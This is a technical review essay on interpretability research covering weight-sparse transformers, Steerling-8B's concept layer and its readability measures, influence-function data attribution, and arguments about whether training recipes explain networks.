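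The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second this way and about 60 trillion any other way. The nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered, so they don't form solid blocks. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues think sparse networks will never be as efficient as dense ones. At 100 times the compute, DeepSeek's $5.6 million training run for V3 would have cost $560 million. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the extra computing a "terrible cost" and treats the need to train a special model as a drawback he accepts to get clean circuits.

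He and his colleagues therefore suggest using sparse models to study dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model together with translators between its activations and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) also starts from an already trained dense model.

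OpenAI released the sparse models, so other researchers could test them. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the main results but presented evidence that the circuits do not match the network's real computations. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged part of this problem. If a part of the network is irrelevant to a task, replacing its activation with one from unrelated text should not hurt performance. This test was much harder for their circuits to pass than the test with average activations. Gao and colleagues also rescaled each circuit's final scores before measuring its loss, and were unsure whether that was justified.

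Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without first choosing a task. They set one nonzero weight to zero, found the places in a large sample of text where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. For example, one weight affects predictions at the words "import" and "from". A rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies repairs at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repairs at most 25%. On new text, the rules passed reliably for 15% of the weights they sampled from OpenAI's model. In a pair of models with the same design, the rules passed for 9.6% of weights in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one.

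That pair is the fairest comparison, and it favours sparse training. But most of the nonzero weights still have no short rule, partly because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens. Even when a weight has a rule, the rule describes when the weight matters, not what it does. The benefit may also depend on the kind of network. In vision models, sparse weights reduced the number of connections in circuits about 2.5-fold but did not make neurons easier to interpret. There is also less to gain from special training if the neurons of ordinary language models are already readable, as Arora and colleagues found.

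### A layer of named concepts

The AI company Guide Labs restricts only the end of the network. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) first made a list of concepts. A language model tagged 44 million short passages. Software then grouped the tags by meaning, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates, which left over 33,000 concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing". Another model marked which concepts appear in each passage of the training text. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people rated how well names fitted words typical of each concept. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50.

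The concept layer sits between the last transformer layer and the step that calculates a score for each token. It splits the last layer's activations, h, into three parts:

h = k + u + r

- k is a sum of vectors, one for each named concept, multiplied by how strongly the network detects that concept.
- u is a similar sum over about 100,000 unnamed concepts, which the network develops by itself during training.
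- r is the remainder, h − k − u.

A token's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so it splits in the same way. For example, "umbrella" might score 6.0, of which 2.5 comes from a concept for weather, 1.5 from one for clothing, 1.2 from unnamed concepts and 0.8 from the remainder. Madsen and colleagues stress that this split is exact, which it must be because the remainder is whatever the concepts leave over. The numbers would still add up if somebody shuffled all the concept names. The names get their meaning from training, which penalizes the network for detecting the wrong concepts. Other penalties push u to capture what k misses and to stay independent of k. Training also randomly drops the remainder so that the network relies on it less.

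The team used four measures of readability. Concept loss measures how well the layer detects the listed concepts in new text. Independence loss measures how much the named and unnamed parts overlap. Concept contribution is the share of a token's score that comes from k and u together, ignoring plus and minus signs. Concept alignment is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens a concept most promotes fit its name.

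### Three orders of magnitude

Madsen and colleagues trained networks of many sizes with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of compute. Some were ordinary language models, which write one token at a time, and others were diffusion models, which start with a block of blanks and fill them in any order. The researchers fitted scaling laws, which laboratories use to predict the loss of larger models. The ordinary models' loss fell as compute to the power −0.060 without the concept layer and −0.070 with it. For the diffusion models, the exponents were −0.053 without it and −0.072 with it. Madsen and colleagues conclude that making a network readable raises its loss by a small, fixed amount regardless of scale. All four measures of readability improved with compute in both kinds of model.

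The offset is in the exponents, so the gap in loss changes with compute. Taken literally, the exponents imply that over a thousandfold increase in compute, the models with the concept layer gain about 7% on the others in the first case and 14% in the second. Part of this gain comes from the list's fixed length. The concept layer makes up about 89% of a network with 10 million parameters but only 4% of one with 8 billion, so it handicaps the smallest networks much more than the larger ones.

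The fits become implausible beyond the range of the data. For the ordinary models, they put the unavoidable loss at 1.86 without the concept layer and 1.19 with it, but that loss should depend only on the text, which was the same for both. So the experiments are good evidence that the performance penalty from the concept layer did not grow over the range tested, but they can't be used to predict the penalty for a much larger model.

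The team then trained Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on 1.35 trillion tokens. The small networks had predicted a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. The predictions for readability, from compute alone, were mostly close:

| Measure | Better when | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | 2.16 | 1.55 |
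| Concept contribution | higher | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment | higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

Readability fluctuated during this run. Alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of the main training and then declined, and independence loss rose sharply in the last third. Madsen and colleagues blame the rise on a schedule that hid too much of the text while the network was losing access to the correct concept labels. They changed the schedule and the penalty for the final 150 billion tokens, and independence loss fell.

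On seven standard tests, Steerling-8B scored about 10% below the average of six open models of similar size, which had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute:

| Model | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |

After further training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six tests, against 27.9% to 55.4% for five comparable models. These are respectable results for the compute, but they don't measure how much the concept layer reduces performance. The other models differ from Steerling-8B in their training data and design, and their scores come from their developers' own reports. Madsen and colleagues did not train an 8-billion-parameter model without the concept layer for comparison.

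### How much the four measures prove

The method's developer also chose the measures, and training in the scaling experiments directly rewarded three of them, all except alignment. A network naturally gets better at what its training rewards as it grows, but this doesn't show that people understand it better.

Nearly all of the concepts are absent from any given passage, so a network can achieve a low concept loss by predicting that almost all of them are absent. In one of the team's tests, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts to each passage. A predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would have a loss of about 0.0022, only slightly worse than 0.002.

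A more serious weakness of concept contribution is that it counts the unnamed concepts. A model could reach 0.876 with hardly any contribution from the named ones, and training pushes the unnamed ones to capture whatever the named ones leave out. Ignoring signs also inflates the result. If the named concepts add 10 to a score, the unnamed ones subtract 9 and the remainder adds 1, the concept contribution is 19/20, or 95%, although the remainder supplies half of the final score of 2. Removing the remainder would have made the measure exactly 1, but the team kept it because the model performed noticeably worse without it. The 33,000 named and 100,000 unnamed concepts therefore don't capture everything the model's performance depends on.

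A concept's name can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The concept's numerical contribution would still be exact, but a reader would misunderstand it.

If the network uses a concept's vector to represent that concept, adding the vector should make the network write about the concept. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts the team tried never became active, however strongly their vectors were added. The team then trained the network specifically to respond to added vectors. In the final model, adding vectors scored 1.148 on a combined measure of relevance and fluency. This is about the same as the 1.156 the earlier model scored when the team named the concept in the prompt. So the concept layer gives some control over the output, but so far little more than naming the concept in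 the prompt does.

The transformer layers that detect the concepts are as hard to read as any others. If Steerling-8B completed the sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the concept layer might show that a concept for Texas promoted "Austin", but it could not show whether the network had identified the state first or had memorized the answer. Madsen and colleagues state that they do not claim to make the whole model understandable.

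An independent test would need pairs of models at 8 billion parameters and above, with the same data, design and compute, where only one model in each pair has the concept layer. Outsiders would choose the measures and keep them from the developer until training had finished. They could report the named concepts' contribution separately, and test how well the model performs using named concepts alone by removing the unnamed part and the remainder. Training another model on shuffled concept labels would show which measures improve even when the names mean nothing. The most useful measure would be whether people who see the explanations predict the model's behaviour on new prompts better than people who see only its answers, or people who have an automatic analysis of the ordinary model. The same test would work for weight-sparse models, so researchers could compare the two approaches for the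 first time.

### Where the complexity goes

None of this contradicts the argument that a complete explanation of a good model must be long. For a given batch of questions, Suzuki and Wang's lower limit on loss plus explanation length is the same however the model was trained. Their theorem has no term for a readability penalty that grows with size, so evidence that the penalty stays small does not conflict with it.

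Most of Steerling-8B's complexity remains in the layers before the concepts. In the final model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each token, so the explanation of each prediction is short. But finding out which concepts a new prompt will activate requires running the transformer, which holds about 96% of the parameters.

In a weight-sparse network, some of the complexity moves into the wiring, meaning which weights are nonzero. When one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, recording the position of each takes about 11 bits, on top of perhaps 16 bits for its value. Widening the network without adding nonzero weights increases the number of possible wirings, and Gao and colleagues offer this as a reason why widening improves performance. A person can trace information through the wiring, and needs only nine connections to understand how the model closes a string. Understanding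 everything the model does would still mean reading every connection. For a network with ten million connections, that would take nearly four months at one a second without a break, even though these networks write only simple Python.

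## Explaining how a network was trained instead of what it learned

Reading ten million connections takes months, but the code that trains a network fits on a few pages. Lillicrap and Kording argued in 2019 that, at least for now, studying the code is a better way to understand a network than studying its weights, though they saw reason to study trained networks too. By the code they mean the architecture (which units connect to which), the objective (the loss that training reduces) and the learning rule, such as gradient descent. They suggest that neuroscientists likewise ask how a brain learns to work rather than how it works.

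### What a training recipe contains

The papers on AlexNet and on AlphaGo, a Go program that beat champions, explain their networks this way. Each names the task and the data, then sets out the architecture, loss and learning rule in short equations. A paper can convey all of these except the data. Someone who heard the contents and label of every photograph used to train AlexNet would still not grasp them as a whole.

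In a brain, anatomy and the rules by which synapses change correspond to the code, and experience corresponds to the data. Human DNA contains at most 6 billion bits, less than half as many as the parameter file of a network with a billion parameters. Much of the DNA is redundant, and most of the 20,000 or so genes probably aren't specific to the brain. So the rules of learning might be short enough to understand even if what a person has learned is not. Lillicrap and Kording therefore suggest that people who map a brain's wiring look for recurring patterns, which genes probably specify, instead of recording which neuron connects to which.

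Someone who has only a network's weights can use it for the task it already does, but someone who knows how it was trained can train it on something else, change the design, or keep it from learning certain things. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which O'Brien and others trained three models with 6.9 billion parameters on differently filtered text. Filtering out text related to biological hazards kept models from learning about them, without anyone having to find that knowledge in the weights, and further training did not easily restore it. Changes to the data can have odd side effects. In another experiment in the same survey, adding one person's private details to the training data made a model memorize other people's details about 7.5 times as much.

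The recipe for the nine-parameter network, which consists of the layout, the squared loss, gradient descent and four examples, doesn't determine which function the network learns. One choice of weights that fits all four examples gives max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and another gives max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁). When both inputs are 0.5, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Gradient descent can end near either, depending on where it starts. A person who knows the recipe but not the weights can't tell what the network will output for this unfamiliar input, or how it computes any of its outputs.

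### The order in which abilities appear

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar proposal for AI research. They want researchers to ask why a model developed a behaviour, whereas most now ask why a finished model gave some output. They would measure progress by whether researchers can predict a model's properties from its training setup, intervene when training is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces desired properties. So far, the loss is the main thing laboratories routinely predict.

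*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether abilities are predictable too, using copies of open language models that their developers had saved during training. There were about twenty copies per model, from the first trillion tokens. The models came from four families and had 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Of the 91 tasks, 53 were simple, such as putting a word in capitals, and 38 chained simple tasks together, such as turning "write" into "WRITING". An ability counted as present from the first copy whose accuracy passed a fixed threshold, 80% in the main comparison.

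Abilities appeared in much the same order in every model. Copying came early, then simple changes to words, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation, and later multi-step arithmetic. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task appeared no earlier than either of its parts. It appeared before one part in 19 cases and before both in three.

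The agreement depends on how one defines an ability. It dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues set the threshold at a share of each model's own best score. They suggest that a weak model can reach most of its best score and still be bad at the task, which seems a good reason to prefer the fixed threshold.

They also estimated the learning curves of combined tasks without testing the saved copies on them. For each combined task, they compared the model's internal activity on that task with its activity on the others, then combined the other tasks' curves according to the similarity. The estimates accounted for 68–84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. When they used only the simple tasks' curves, the typical error rose by 13.5 percentage points, so knowing when a model learns the simple tasks is not enough to estimate when it learns their combination. The method cannot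 forecast learning, because it uses activity only from prompts that the model answers correctly, which requires the model to have already learned the task.

The same limitation affects most of this research. Barez and colleagues report that nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs comes from looking back over finished runs. In the network that learned to add modulo 113, the circuit for adding angles grew gradually while accuracy on unseen pairs was still low, but Nanda's team could measure this only because they had already worked out the finished circuit. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) similarly reports that the attention circuits supporting factual recall form while performance is on a plateau, so a developer who watched only the test scores would miss the change.

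### Tracing an answer to its training data

Another way to connect a recipe with a particular answer is to ask which training examples the answer depends on. Retraining without each example in turn would settle it, but at the cost of one training run per example. An influence function estimates the effect from the finished network:

influence = g_answer · H⁻¹ g_example

Here g_answer lists the slopes of the loss on the answer, one per parameter, and g_example lists the slopes of the loss on the training example. H measures the curvature of the training loss, or how quickly its slopes change as the parameters move.

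Suppose a network has two parameters, the answer's slopes are (1, 1), example A's are (2, 0) and example B's are (0, 1). Ignoring H, A scores 2 and B scores 1. If the curvature is 8 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, the scores become 2/8 = 0.25 and 1. B now matters more, because the rest of the data would hold the first parameter almost in place even without A. (In the language of sloppy models, the first parameter is stiff.)

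For a large network, H is far too big to store, and so are the slopes for millions of examples. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compress both in *LoRIF*. They shrink each example's slopes in a layer to a smaller grid of numbers, then store an approximation of the grid as one column multiplied by one row. A 100 by 100 grid then takes 200 numbers instead of 10,000. They keep only the strongest directions of H. In a test with 233,000 training examples, scoring 1,000 queries took 7 seconds, compared with 211 for an earlier method. The largest model they tried, Apertus-70B, has 70 billion parameters, and they traced its outputs to 3.8 million examples. These examples came from fine-tuning, though, and the model's first training used vastly more text.

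The only direct check on such scores is to remove data, retrain and see what changes, which is impractical to do repeatedly with a model of 70 billion parameters. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, ran this check on models of 86 and 152 million parameters that learned arithmetic from scratch. They used it to test MAGIC, a more exact method that works backwards through every training step. Over stretches of 100 steps in the larger model, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of at least 0.86 with the results of retraining, and at least 0.99 in three stretches out of four.

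Over the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps, the method broke down for the same reason that early deep networks did. The gradient grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, and even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³ over the full run. Nearly half the scores overflowed. Capping the gradient kept the scores finite, but they were hardly better than chance.

Even the accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them. With a different random seed, batch size or optimiser, the ranking of the same examples was almost unrelated, with a correlation of at most 0.09. Kinds of data had more consistent effects. When Lee and colleagues continued training the larger model without worked examples, it solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. (The test used the same format as the worked examples, so some of this may reflect format rather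 than arithmetic.)

High-scoring examples may also have little obvious connection to the answer. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained models of GPT-2's design on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They then traced the answers that only the model trained on the full text got right. For phrases like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the pattern, but for facts, at most 35% mentioned both things the fact connects. In a model trained on Wikipedia, about two-thirds mentioned only one, such as Paris without France.

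The method may be only partly at fault, because many answers may not depend on any particular sentence. The full Wikipedia model answered correctly on about 660 of the facts tested, and the model trained without the supporting sentences still got roughly 400 of those right. Those 400 probably include some facts whose supporting sentences the filter missed because they were worded unusually, and may include some lucky guesses, since the test was multiple choice.

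Researchers can trace the origin of a network's parts in the same way. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, they make B more likely after the next A. When the researchers retrained models of up to 160 million parameters without the most influential examples, at most 10% of the data, the heads formed later. Repeating those examples made the heads form sooner, while removing or repeating random examples made hardly any difference. Many of the influential examples were repetitive markup such as XML. The heads ended up about equally strong whether these examples were removed or repeated, and still developed to some extent when training ignored a random 95% of all examples. The influential examples therefore affect how soon the heads form, but their formation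 seems to depend on repetition throughout the text. Chen and colleagues also traced heads in a model with 7 billion parameters, but did not retrain it to check the results.

### The case that training is opaque too

Lillicrap and Kording consider it undeniable that people understand the training code. Bonini also understood every rule in his simulated firm, and he could not explain why the firm behaved as it did. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, raise this kind of objection to the training of networks. Their argument has four steps:

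1. Not knowing why a network makes a prediction is one problem. Not understanding how its weights change during training, and what results from this, is another, which they call learning opacity.
2. Training is a dynamical system, meaning one whose state changes over time according to a rule. The weights are the state, the learning algorithm is the rule and the training data is the environment.
3. Complex systems in nature are hard to understand because they are sensitive to their starting point, contain feedback and depend on their environment. Training has all three properties.
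4. Removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn, so some of the opacity may be irreducible.

They illustrate sensitivity with a formula from population biology, in which a population of x in one generation becomes 4x(1 − x) in the next. A population that starts at 0.51 is at 0.530 after ten generations, while one that starts at 0.52 is at 0.996. For networks, they cite a case in which changing one number in the distribution of starting weights determined whether training worked at all.

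Training involves feedback because each weight's next step depends on the gradient, which depends on all the weights, and each step changes those weights. In realistic networks, researchers struggle to find a useful theory of how the weights will change. They run experiments and generalize from the results, some of which other researchers have failed to reproduce.

The environment affects training through both the choice of data and its order. In a 2017 experiment, an invisible change to a single training image flipped a network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

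Stein and Raidl concede that researchers, unlike people who study the weather, have an exact description of their system, since the algorithm is its own perfect model. But researchers lack "pragmatic understanding", the ability to anticipate roughly what will happen without doing the full calculation, and to control it. Chirimuuta applies a similar test to models of the brain.

The argument works better for individual weights than for training as a whole. Its example of starting weights even counts against it. An engineer who can use simple arithmetic to predict that starting weights that are too small will make the signal vanish in a deep network has a pragmatic understanding of the failure. The researchers whom Stein and Raidl cite for this sensitivity used such arithmetic to choose better starting weights.

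Training may also be predictable in outline even if its details are not, as with the cellular automata that have simple summaries. The influence of single examples changed with the seed, but removing worked examples stopped the arithmetic with every seed Lee and colleagues tried. Abilities appeared in a similar order in models with different training data. Stein and Raidl suggest looking for the right level of coarse-graining, and leave open whether explanations of training carry over from one dataset to another. They show why training is hard to understand, but they don't show that any important part of it must stay opaque.

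### When a recipe counts as an explanation

The recipe, the data and the seed together determine every weight, but the recipe is a worse explanation of a particular answer than the weights are. To get from the recipe to the answer, somebody has to carry out the whole training, which can take millions of processor-hours, and they end up with the same weights they couldn't read in the first place. Getting the answer from the finished model takes seconds, and the weights at least allow experiments such as swapping Texas for California.

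The recipe is more useful for questions about networks that nobody has trained yet. One model's weights don't show what twice as much data would have done, but a formula fitted to small training runs can give a good estimate of a larger run's loss, as OpenAI's did for GPT-4. It seems fair to call a recipe an explanation only if we can use it to predict the result without the full training run.

Biderman and colleagues are stricter, pointing out that someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good training procedure by trying enough settings, without knowing why either works. By that standard, the formula for the loss is a sign of progress towards an explanation, but they would still want a theory of why the loss falls as it does.

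Lillicrap and Kording do not rule out a compact description of what a trained network does. They say a useful description would let people write the program directly, without training. The algorithm for adding modulo 113 meets this standard because anyone can program it from the formula, but nobody has such a description of a large language model.
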